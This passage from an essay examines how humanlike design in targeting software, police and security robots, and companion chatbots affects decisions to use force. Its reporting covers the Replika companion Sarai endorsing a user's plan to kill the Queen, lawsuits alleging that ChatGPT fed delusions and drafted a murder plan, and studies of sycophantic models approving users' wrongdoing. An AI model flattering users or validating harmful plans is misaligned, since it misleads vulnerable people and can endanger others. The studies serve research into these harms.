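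Screens do not always produce emotional distance. Drone crews often form deep emotional bonds with the people they watch, and many suffer lasting mental health problems like those of other combat veterans, according to research that Johnson (2023) cites in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*. A crew that has watched a man for weeks may know him better than an infantryman knows the enemy in the next trench. A planner who sends a missile to a set of coordinates also kills from a distance, but may see nobody.

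### Should a military machine seem human?

Johnson, a scholar of international politics, thinks soldiers will be especially likely to anthropomorphise AI systems, because the software is hard to understand and their lives may depend on working with it. He warns that they may mistake a machine's speed and accuracy for tactical judgment, and may pay less attention to tasks they share with it. When something goes wrong, a humanlike machine could serve as a scapegoat. Soldiers might also come to care more about a machine teammate than about the life of an enemy.

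Johnson concedes that the evidence for such dangers is anecdotal and does not justify banning humanlike designs. In one experiment, a simulation described by Defence Connect, teams were 12 percent less likely to endanger a robot with a personality than one without, and they accepted more risk to themselves. This is more worrying than the accounts of the bomb-disposal operators, who said attachment did not affect their decisions. But the added risk fell on the robot's teammates, so the simulation does not show that soldiers would care less about an enemy or a civilian.

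Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) make the opposite case in *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, arguing that soldiers can coordinate with a machine faster if they can read its behaviour as they read a person's. Drivers can often tell from the way another car moves that its driver is impatient or about to turn. If an unmanned truck in a military convoy gave no such cues, the people driving beside it might misjudge its next move. A machine's gaze, gestures and tone of voice could give soldiers the same kind of information without making them look away from a fight to read a display.

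This benefit applies mainly to what Cappuccio and colleagues call "hot" situations, such as combat, where people act quickly on what they perceive. The researchers expect humanlike cues to matter little in "cold" work, such as planning at a desk. They admit that evidence on the convoy question is sparse, so both sides argue largely from civilian research and common sense.

Their positions conflict less than it seems, because they mostly concern different uses of the same cues. A robot that turns its head before crossing a soldier's line of fire gives the soldier accurate information about the robot. A designer could accept that cue and still reject an animated face that looks grave while recommending a strike, because the expression gives the operator no information about the target.

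The distinction between hot and cold work also gives designers little reason to add a face to targeting software, which people mostly use at desks. But desk work can become hot, as it did with the Patriot missile system in Iraq, which Cummings describes as giving operators ten seconds to veto the computer's decision. The system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. With so little time, an operator may have to rely on the quick impressions that Cappuccio and colleagues associate with combat.

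Some armed forces have already chosen humanlike advisers. Cappuccio and colleagues describe Australian software that gave units real-time information through virtual human characters, although text and graphs would have been easier to build. They take this as a sign that the designers were not worried about distraction or misplaced trust, but the choice is not evidence that the characters improved anyone's decisions.

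### What targeting software shows in 2026

The main US targeting platform is Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar and other sources. Computer-vision models identify possible targets, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen.

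The user can select one of these targets and see which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. The software ranks these options, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and the time each would take. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described the process at a company event as "Left click, right click, left click" (quoted in *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military*, 2026).

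Maven also includes assistants built on language models. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst typed questions about the battlefield, and the assistant replied with information and proposed courses of action. CSIS reports that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. These public accounts mention no face, spoken voice or display of emotion, though classified versions may differ. The wording of the assistants' replies appears to be the most expressive part of the system.

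Conversational software is also spreading through routine military work. In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT to the tools it allows for unclassified tasks, as Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. An officer who has come to trust a chatbot with paperwork may bring that trust to a targeting assistant that writes in a similar style, though nobody seems to have studied this.

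### Claude in the Iran war

During the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which began in February 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Claude, Anthropic's language model, powered Maven's language features at the time. According to a Georgia Tech page, the military used the two together for real-time targeting and deciding which targets to strike first.

One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. It killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

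No public evidence shows that Claude's manner contributed to this strike or any other. The published accounts do not include what Claude wrote about any target, who read it or whether they believed it. The phrase "too much reliance on AI" could equally describe someone who trusted a yellow box. The case does show that a conversational system can now be close to decisions about killing, so its wording deserves the kind of testing a new display or trigger would get.

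The wording can also change when the language model is replaced, even if the rest of the screen stays the same. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to move all its classified AI work to other models by October 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude. Language models differ in how confident they sound and how readily they object, so such a change may alter how an assistant influences its users.

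### What "a human decides" leaves open

US policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Military leaders make similar promises about targeting software. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

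A person can make the final decision while exercising very little judgment. In the drone simulation, every participant made the final decision on whether to fire, yet most gave in when a machine contradicted them at random. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review a target. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, which gives some idea of the pressure, although teams work in parallel and may have had much longer to review a particular target.

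Faster software could leave more time for judgment. Drew Cukor, the first head of the Maven project, says analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous. That depends on how commanders use the time it saves. In exercises, a team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. This suggests that the military has used at least part of the gain to shrink teams rather than to do more checking.

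Combining many programs into one may also remove chances to catch a mistake. Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley's office in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. People used to move detections between such systems by hand, which was slow and must have introduced errors, but each transfer also gave somebody a reason to look at the target again.

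### Making the operator accept responsibility

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues proposed software that would do the opposite of a moral buffer. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe a "responsibility advisor" for people who send out armed robots. It does not recommend harm, as an adviser in the drone experiments does. It takes the operator through five steps before a mission:

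1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and the software checks whether they are authorised.
2. The operator selects a mission that a commander has already approved.
3. The software explains, one by one, the rules that oblige the robot to use force. The operator has to accept each rule and can read about similar cases from past conflicts.
4. The software shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, and the operator accepts these too.
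5. The operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

During the mission, the robot may fire only if its rules require it to and none forbids it. Arkin and colleagues suggest it may be wisest not to let anyone override a prohibition. If a military insists on an override, two authorised people would have to approve it separately. They would first see each rule they were about to break, with an explanation, and the system would automatically notify military lawyers and international authorities. One person could stop the robot from firing, and no explanation would be needed.

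The override logic has a possible flaw. It combines the robot's own setting with the operator's override through an "exclusive or", so an override reverses the robot's setting, whatever it is. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop the robot from firing at a truck, and the truck then parks beside a mosque, where the robot's own rules also forbid firing. If the override is still active, it reverses that prohibition and the robot may fire. A separate stop command that always took priority would avoid this.

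Arkin and colleagues tested only whether the software showed the right information. An experimenter played an inexperienced user in two scenarios, one based on a real gathering of Taliban fighters in a cemetery. The software correctly warned that the laws of war prohibited an attack there. The test did not measure whether such warnings made users follow the law more closely, which the researchers were still studying.

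Arkin's design may not change operators' decisions. People who tick the same boxes before every mission may stop reading them. The operator also accepts responsibility before knowing who the robot will encounter, which is a weaker commitment than approving a particular strike. The design does make it harder to claim afterwards that nobody was in charge, and that could be worth having even if it changes no decisions.

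### Seven design choices

In the table, "tested" means that researchers varied the feature and measured decisions about using force, even if only in a simulation. "Inferred" means that the evidence comes from other features or other kinds of decision.

| Design choice | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or written advice | Tested | In the drone simulation, people gave in to a talking device slightly more often than to a text box |
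| Neutral or personal tone of voice | Untested | None on decisions about force |
| First-person recommendations | Untested | None on decisions about force |
| Confidence displays | Inferred | A risk scale lowered cadets' felt responsibility but did not significantly change how often they attacked |
| Images of likely victims | Inferred | Milgram's experiments, the ladybug experiment and the blur filters |
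| Forced statements of reasons | Inferred | People who had to justify themselves made fewer errors in a flight simulator |
| Named human approval | Untested | Arkin's prototype, with no measure of users' decisions |

Speech has an advantage when an operator's eyes are busy, and the small difference between the talking device and the text box gives little reason to forbid spoken advice. Nobody seems to have compared a flat voice with a warm or urgent one giving the same advice about force. Until someone does, a flat voice is the safer choice, because urgency in the voice could influence the operator without giving them any information about the target.

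Language models commonly write "I recommend", which encourages operators to treat the software as if it could reason about morality. A 2012 report by a US defence advisory board, quoted by Johnson, warned that treating unmanned systems this way distracts from designing proper rules for their use. But "strike recommended" may be no better, since it names no source and an operator could take it for a superior's view. A more useful message would name the software and its evidence, for example: "The image model classed this vehicle as a missile launcher from two pictures taken at 06:10." This change is easy to make and gives the operator something to check.

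A confidence figure can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of missile launchers and wrongly flags 10 percent of other vehicles. If 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in an area are launchers, the model will flag 18 launchers and 98 other vehicles. Fewer than one in six of the flagged vehicles would be a launcher, although an operator who saw "90 percent accurate" might expect nine in ten. The display should show how often similar detections have proved correct in similar conditions.

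A model's confidence about an image doesn't show whether other information about the target is still true. The model can identify a building correctly while the record of who uses it is years old. If the reports about outdated intelligence in Minab are right, the date when someone last confirmed the building's use would have been more valuable than any confidence percentage.

Images of the likely victims draw attention to the people at risk, but they can also mislead. A satellite picture of a school shows the roof but not the children inside. One visible civilian may draw attention away from 20 people indoors. A military could also choose pictures that encourage a strike, such as photographs of people the enemy has killed. An estimate of who is inside, with its source and date, would account for people cameras cannot see. The interface could add live video where it is available, although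 watching deaths on a screen may harm the operators.

Requiring people to give reasons for their decisions has the best experimental support outside the military. Cummings describes a flight simulator study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people who had to justify their strategies and results were less likely to follow wrong automated advice or miss problems that the automation failed to report. They also performed better overall. The benefit presumably came from expecting to answer to somebody. Selecting "military necessity" as the first option on a menu would not have the same effect, and neither would submitting a justification drafted by the chatbot that proposed the strike.

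Commanders may object that they don't have time to write a reason for each target. If each reason took three minutes, 1,000 targets would require 50 hours of work, or two and a half hours each for a team of 20. That seems acceptable for a building that will be there tomorrow, but it may not be for a launcher that is about to fire, so a military could require written reasons only for fixed targets.

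Of these measures, named approval comes closest to the human control that officials promise, but a name alone does not show that anyone exercised judgment. It could even leave the signer worse off, since observers tend to blame anyone who could in theory have intervened. An approval screen should therefore record how long the person had to decide and what information they saw, so that investigators can also hold responsible whoever decided how quickly approvals had to be made.

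It is also unclear how many people should sign. Cummings recommends involving as few as possible, because people make less effort when they share a task, while Arkin and colleagues require two for an override. Two people may each assume that the other has checked the target. It might help to have one confirm what the target is and the other confirm who else is there.

Armed forces could test all these choices in their regular exercises by planting errors, such as a school listed as a barracks. Different teams would use different versions of the same screen, and the organisers would count how many teams wrongly approved the strike. They would also need to plant correct targets, because otherwise a screen that made people reject every target would get a perfect score. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that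 prevent such harm because they rarely ask for them.

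## What does the evidence mean for police and security robots?

People on the street see a patrol robot's face and hear its voice, while the officer who controls it may see only a camera feed and a few buttons. A friendly exterior may therefore make people more willing to accept the robot without changing how the officer sees the person in front of it.

In the security robot experiments described here, participants watched a robot guard deal with somebody else or dealt with one themselves, but none of them controlled it. The results can indicate whether the public would tolerate an armed robot, but not whether its design makes an officer quicker to use force.

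### Public trust in a robot with a weapon

Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues (2019), in *Trusting Robocop*, showed 200 online participants a staged two-minute video of a robot guarding a checkpoint. The robot had a male voice, a screen and moving arms, but no eyes or other facial features. Two men showed their badges and the robot let them in. It turned away a third, who looked confused and came closer to scan his badge again. The robot gave a final warning, signalled that force was authorised and shone a high-intensity strobe light at him until he covered his eyes and left. The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault.

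Women trusted the robot somewhat more than men did. On seven-point scales, they rated it as more capable (4.73 against 4.30) and better-intentioned (3.11 against 2.62), though neither group rated its intentions highly. This may not hold for other robots, since *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) cites a study in which women were less receptive than men to the idea of police robots on patrol. All participants in *Trusting Robocop* saw the same robot, so the experiment cannot show how its voice or its lack of a face affected them.

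Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would want such a robot in 11 settings. Military installations had the highest average, at 3.46. The only other settings above the midpoint were forward military bases (3.24) and government buildings (3.06). Police stations averaged 2.89, high-crime neighbourhoods 2.74, crowd control at public events 2.36 and low-crime neighbourhoods 2.19. Everyone had just watched the robot use its weapon, and nobody saw an unarmed version, so the ratings can't show how much of the reluctance was due to the weapon, or whether people would support arming a robot that police already use.

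In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues showed 320 people a similar video but varied what they were told about the robot's reliability and its intentions towards people. Reliability affected both trust, meaning people's willingness to depend on the robot, and how trustworthy they judged it to be. The stated intentions affected perceived trustworthiness. *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) reports a further experiment with 340 people, who trusted the robot more when it was described as benevolent than when it was described as protecting itself. The effect of these stated aims also depended on how much decision-making authority the robot had, and they may matter most when it can choose whether to act on them. In both experiments, people again preferred military to public use.

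Neither experiment changed the robot's face. But a police department could make any robot announce its good intentions aloud, at almost no cost. If the announcement raised trust without making the robot more reliable, people might feel safer near an armed robot that was just as dangerous as before.

A security robot's appearance may also affect how people respond to it. Ye and Robert (2023), in *Human Security Robot Interaction and Anthropomorphism*, had 60 people each meet one of three security robots in virtual reality. People rated the humanoid Pepper higher on ability and integrity than a Knightscope patrol robot, which has no human shape, and were keener to see it used. The study had only about 20 people per robot, and the robots differed in many ways, so it is hard to tell which feature people preferred.

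A security robot's manners may matter more than its shape. *Politeness Counts* (2022) describes four experiments in which people saw images or animations of a guard controlling access to a place. The guard's politeness strongly affected their impressions, but whether the guard was a robot or a human made no difference.

### Obedience to a robot guard

A field study first reported in *Robot authority and human obedience* (2017) tested whether a more forceful manner makes people obey a robot. Siddharth Agrawal and Mary-Anne Williams put a PR2, a large two-armed robot, in front of a building's exit on two Sunday afternoons. It told anyone who approached that the exit was closed and they should use another one 30 metres away. The people it spoke to had not signed up for an experiment and could easily walk round the robot to the door.

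For part of the time, the robot only spoke, followed people with its gaze and held a sign with the same message. Later it had no sign, but if people kept approaching, it made itself taller and spread its arms. People rated this version more aggressive (2.35 out of 5, against 1.73), but only 29 of 48 (60%) obeyed it, compared with 29 of 37 (78%) for the gentler version.

That difference could be due to chance, and the sign may have made the gentler robot more believable. Among people who met the more forceful version, those who obeyed did not find it more aggressive than those who walked past did. This comparison is also weak, because the robot spread its arms only at people who had already ignored its first instruction. The study does not support the idea that a patrol robot needs a threatening manner, but people who obeyed only had to take a short detour.

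Obedience can still affect how often officers use force. If people understand and follow a robot's instructions, fewer encounters will reach the point where an officer considers force. The man in the checkpoint video seemed not to understand the robot's instructions, so clearer ones might have protected him better than a kinder face would have.

### Dallas and San Francisco

In July 2016 a sniper killed five police officers in Dallas and then held out in a college building. Police killed him with explosives fixed to a remotely operated bomb-disposal robot, which they drove close to him. Dallas police were the first to kill a suspect with a robot, as Har and Lauer report in *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’* (2022).

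Expressive design is unlikely to explain that decision, since the robot was a plain machine built to handle bombs. There is also little sign that the robot served as a moral buffer, because the police chief publicly accepted responsibility for approving the plan and said he would do it again.

An officer facing a gunman may have to shoot at once in self-defence, but an officer steering a robot from behind a wall can often wait, keep talking or try something else. In Dallas, police used the robot to kill a man they could not safely reach, while keeping officers out of danger. They argued that the alternatives would have put more officers in grave danger.

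Remote machines can also make killing unnecessary. *California Deputies Used Drone With Magnet to Disarm Suspect During Standoff* (2026) describes how sheriff's deputies in Sacramento County used a drone carrying a magnet to take a suspect's weapon. Police who own both machines that can kill and machines that can disarm still have to choose which to use.

In late 2022 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, approved a policy that let police use robots to kill in extreme situations. The police said they had no plans to fit robots with guns but wanted the option of sending in robots carrying explosives. About a week later, after protests, the board reversed its decision and barred lethal use for the time being.

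This suggests that a robot's appearance could affect harm without influencing its operator. Elected councils often decide which machines police may buy and how they may use them, and voters mostly know these machines by their appearance. If a pleasant appearance makes a robot easier to approve, more officers will have one available during a standoff. San Francisco's debate did not test this, because it was about lethal force rather than the robots' looks.

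### Police robots in use in 2026

Some of the most humanlike police robots now direct traffic in China, where Hangzhou put 15 on its streets in May 2026. People's Daily's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a 1.88-metre figure on wheels, with a police cap, a reflective vest and a voice that runs on a language model. It gives directions and politely asks riders who have crossed the stop line to move back. If someone ignores three reminders, the robot sends the evidence to a police centre.

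The robots move between set positions without remote control, although police can monitor and dispatch them. They carry no guns and cannot make arrests, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Popa (2026) also reports in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that human officers still handle enforcement. The manufacturer, SUPCON, said in August that nearly 50 were working in about eight cities and that it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. Zhang reports in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* that a different humanoid, which walks on two legs, gave warnings and answered questions at the race in November.

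SUPCON says its robots recognise violations with more than 95 percent accuracy and have issued over 170,000 warnings. If 5 percent of the warnings were wrong, about 8,500 were mistaken. These mistakes are a minor nuisance when the robot only gives a polite reminder and a person decides on any penalty. The same error rate would be far more serious for the checkpoint robot in the video, which also gave warnings but then used its weapon on its own.

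Recent American purchases look less human. Seattle police introduced a four-legged Spot robot for their arson and bomb squad in November 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Seattle Police unveil new 4-legged robot for arson, bomb investigations* (2026). It cost $360,000, and the department already plans to buy another, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026). Spot's manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, pledged in 2022 not to arm its general-purpose robots or help others do so. But the Dallas robot was not built as a weapon either, so a city that wants to prevent its police from using robots as weapons needs its own rule against it.

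San Diego's council unanimously approved a donated robotic tactical vehicle in July, according to Police1's *San Diego approved to deploy new TAC-CAT* (2026). Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites a count by the news site Proof News of at least 21 security robot systems that American organisations have tried over the past decade. Singapore wants humanoid robots to help with dangerous police tasks and prison work by 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026). None of these reports describes a police robot that uses force on a person without a human making the decision.

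### Choosing a voice, a face and a view of the suspect

During a standoff, an officer can speak through the robot or leave the talking to software. If the officer speaks, the suspect knows that a person is listening, and the officer has to talk with someone they may be about to hurt. Milgram's participants refused more often when the victim was close to them, which is some reason to think that talking with a suspect would make officers more reluctant to use force. It could have the opposite effect if the suspect spends the conversation threatening them.

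A synthetic officer never loses its temper, and politeness evidently improves people's impressions of a guard, so there are good reasons to use one for directions and traffic reminders. In a standoff, however, a suspect who says he is putting down his gun may be talking only to software. A synthetic voice can also hide who is in charge. When the checkpoint robot signalled that force was authorised, the man in front of it could not tell who had authorised it. A police department might find this vagueness convenient if it deflects blame. Any warning of force should name the officer in command.

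A friendly face on an armed device is harder to justify. Barrow and Moore (2025) found that the shape and size of a robot's eyes affect how trustworthy it seems. The eyes provide no information about the weapon or the person controlling it, so someone who trusts an armed robot because of its eyes may come closer than is safe.

A menacing exterior isn't obviously better. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* reports that some American residents have found the futuristic look of police robots frightening, and that one objection called a robot "another danger for Black & Latino residents". The second complaint is about how police might use the robot, so a softer design would not address it. A plain exterior with a clear notice stating that the robot is armed and who controls it would be more useful to people nearby.

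What the officer can see and hear through the robot probably affects his decision more than how the robot looks. Live pictures and sound can show that a suspect's hands are empty, that he is trying to surrender or that somebody else is in the room. The ladybug experiment suggests that they do not fully replace being there. With a one-second delay, a man who has lowered his gun could still appear to be aiming it. If the picture or sound fails, the robot should not be able to use force until the officer can see and hear the suspect again.

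These recommendations rest mostly on public opinion and on experiments outside policing. Trained officers may react differently from online volunteers, because they have met real threats and have colleagues to protect. *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Cues and Explanations on Trust Formation* describes an experiment closer to an operator's work, in which 54 people carried out simulated military house searches in virtual reality. It tested how subtle humanlike cues affect trust in a robot before and after it makes a mistake. Researchers could adapt this for police officers by using the same armed suspect in every run and varying whether the officers spoke through the robot themselves or let a synthetic voice speak for them. The main measures would be how long officers waited before using force, and how often they used it on a suspect who was trying to surrender.

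## How does a companion's warmth affect what users do to it and to others?

A private user at home with a chatbot is also an operator, but usually has no commander or colleague to intervene and no rulebook to follow. Jaswant Singh Chail, an isolated 19-year-old in England, created a companion called Sarai on Replika, an app that lets users talk to an artificial friend or partner and see it on the screen. On 5 December 2021 he told Sarai that he was an assassin. Sarai replied that it was impressed and that he was "different from the others", according to messages read out in court by the prosecutor and reported by VICE. On Christmas morning Chail walked through the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill Queen Elizabeth II.

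### What the court found about Sarai

The judge set out many of the exchanges in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023):

- **11 December.** Chail said he would probably die achieving his purpose. Sarai said it wanted to prevent that, and that his purpose was to live.
- **17 December.** He said he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai called this "very wise", according to Fortune (2023).
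- **18 December.** He asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. It said it was "a robot through and through", but the next day it said their love was real.
- **22 December.** He asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and Sarai reassured him that this would be all right.
- **24 December.** He said he would die the next day. Sarai said it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

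The chatbot did not give Chail the idea. The judge found that he had thought of killing the Queen earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic, and he bought the crossbow three weeks before he joined Replika. By Christmas Day he had lost touch with reality. He believed he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot and would join the angel after he died.

Two psychiatrists thought Sarai might have strengthened Chail's resolve. The one treating him said his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement Sarai seemed to have given. The other, engaged by the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic but agreed that the chatbot's supportive programming may have reinforced his intentions. Hilliard recorded these opinions but did not himself find that Sarai had encouraged or caused the attack.

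The judge did accept that one of Sarai's remarks had helped to end Chail's plan. Chail told police he had remembered Sarai telling him that his purpose was to live, and the judge repeated this as the reason Chail gave up the plan. The evidence for this is mainly Chail's own account, which he gave two months later. An officer with a taser had confronted him, though Chail denied that this changed his mind. He received nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence.

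Sarai was affectionate throughout, but it approved of Chail's plans on some days and opposed his dying on others. If his account is right, the same warm companion both supported the attack and helped to stop it. Its warmth alone therefore can't explain its influence, and what it said may have mattered more.

### Allegations in later lawsuits

Several lawsuits now claim that a chatbot contributed to violence against other people. Most concern ChatGPT, a general assistant rather than a dedicated companion. The estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her and himself in Connecticut, sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. In September 2026, 30 new suits over ChatGPT's alleged role in a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, brought the total of consumer harm and wrongful death suits against OpenAI to more than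 50 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

Other suits concern the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and argues that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect OpenAI (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

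In another case, James Gates of North Carolina says in a complaint that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusion that he was abusive and then wrote a "personalized plan" for murdering him (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Gates calls the chatbot an "echo chamber". OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police (Daily Pioneer, *US man sues OpenAI*).

These are claims by people suing for damages, not findings by a court. They describe two kinds of help. A chatbot that agrees with someone's false belief about their husband may influence them through its conversational manner, but a cold and formal chatbot could write a murder plan just as well. Lawsuits also can't show how often chatbots make violence more likely, because nobody sues when a chatbot talks a user out of it.

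### What happens when a chatbot takes the user's side?

Researchers can test how an agreeable chatbot affects ordinary quarrels, though they can't ethically test whether it leads to murder. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them too much. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but eleven language models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average.

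The models also responded to statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Of the replies that took a clear position, 47 percent endorsed the act.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with a model set to approve or disapprove of their actions. Everyone rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

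| Experiment | People | Approval raised belief in being right by | Approval lowered willingness to repair by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral wording | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to be from a human or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points (10%) |

The effect on willingness to repair was smallest in the live chats, which most resemble ordinary use. People presumably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of those who had received disapproval. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but it is still easier than apologising in person.

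The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison, so disapproval may have caused part of each difference by making people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may partly explain why they made people less willing to make amends, although the analysis was exploratory. That explanation would fit the suggestion that an operator is more likely to reconsider when a machine describes the victim.

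People nevertheless rated the approving replies as better, trusted the model more and were 13 percent more willing to use it again. A company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could therefore make it more sycophantic without intending to.

### Can warmth matter without agreement?

Warmth, agreement with the user and a humanlike voice can vary independently, so a study of one may reveal little about the others. A chatbot can be warm while disagreeing, as in "That sounds painful, and I'm sorry, but you owe her an apology," or cold while agreeing, as in "Your action was justified." It can deliver either sentence as text or in a humanlike voice.

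The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues tested warmth separately from agreement. Some replies were friendly, informal and personal, while others gave the same message in neutral, machine-like wording. The wording made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and approval had much the same effect in both styles. The margin of error on the effect of approval was about a third of a point, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of warm wording. It also tested only a single written reply, which is very different from months of affection from a companion.

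Warmth could still matter indirectly, by making a model more likely to agree. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this with five language models. They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the results. They then compared the original and warm versions on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

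The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract apparently describe particular models or conditions. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. A companion's users may be sad or mistaken more often than the people who write standard test questions, so ordinary tests could miss much of the problem.

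To check whether any retraining would have increased errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported that simply instructing a model to be warm also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

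The warm and original versions refused openly harmful requests at similar rates. Warmth training might therefore make a model more willing to agree that a user's wife is plotting against him without making it more willing to explain how to build a bomb. The claim about the wife is a guess, because the test questions were about facts such as the shape of the Earth, not about people the user might hurt.

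The two studies can be combined in a rough calculation. Suppose warmth training made a model approve of a user's bad behaviour in 11 more conversations out of every 100, the same increase as for factual errors when users stated false beliefs. In the live chats, approval lowered willingness to make amends by 0.49 points. Willingness would therefore fall by about half a point in those 11 conversations and stay the same in the other 89. The average drop would be only about 0.05 points, which most experiments would miss, but across hundreds of millions of users it could mean a great many fewer apologies.

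Both studies used text, so they provide no evidence about a humanlike voice. In the drone simulation, people gave in to a talking device only slightly more often than to a text box, but the device was advising strangers on a task, not comforting someone who had come to depend on it.

### Users who abuse the machine

In 2022 the news site Futurism reported that some Replika users were insulting and threatening their AI girlfriends and posting the conversations online. Such posts don't show how common the behaviour is. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) analysed conversations with Jabberwacky, an early text chatbot, and found that about a tenth of the word stems reflected abusive language, so people evidently insult machines that have no humanlike voice.

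A machine that accepts abuse meekly may encourage more of it. UNESCO argued this in *I'd Blush if I Could* (2019), a report named after a reply that Apple's Siri once gave to a sexist insult. UNESCO warned that female-sounding assistants with submissive or playful replies could teach people that women tolerate abuse. The report was a critique rather than an experiment, and it is still uncertain whether cruelty to machines carries over to people.

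In *Empathy Is All You Need*, Chin, Molefi and Yi (2020) assigned 98 people to insult, threaten or swear at three voice assistants. One assistant avoided the subject, one responded with empathy and one retaliated. People felt less angry and more guilty after the empathetic replies than after either of the others. This suggests that warmth can sometimes protect the machine from abuse, or at least make its abuser uncomfortable.

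But participants were abusive because the researchers had told them to be, and the experiment measured their feelings, not whether they became less abusive. In the tower and shock experiments, many people felt bad but carried on. Retaliating is also different from calmly setting a limit, such as "I won't continue if you speak to me like that", which may be the most useful assertive reply to test. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Curry and Rieser (2019) asked people to judge replies to abuse, and polite refusals were rated highly, but this study also didn't measure whether the replies reduced abuse.

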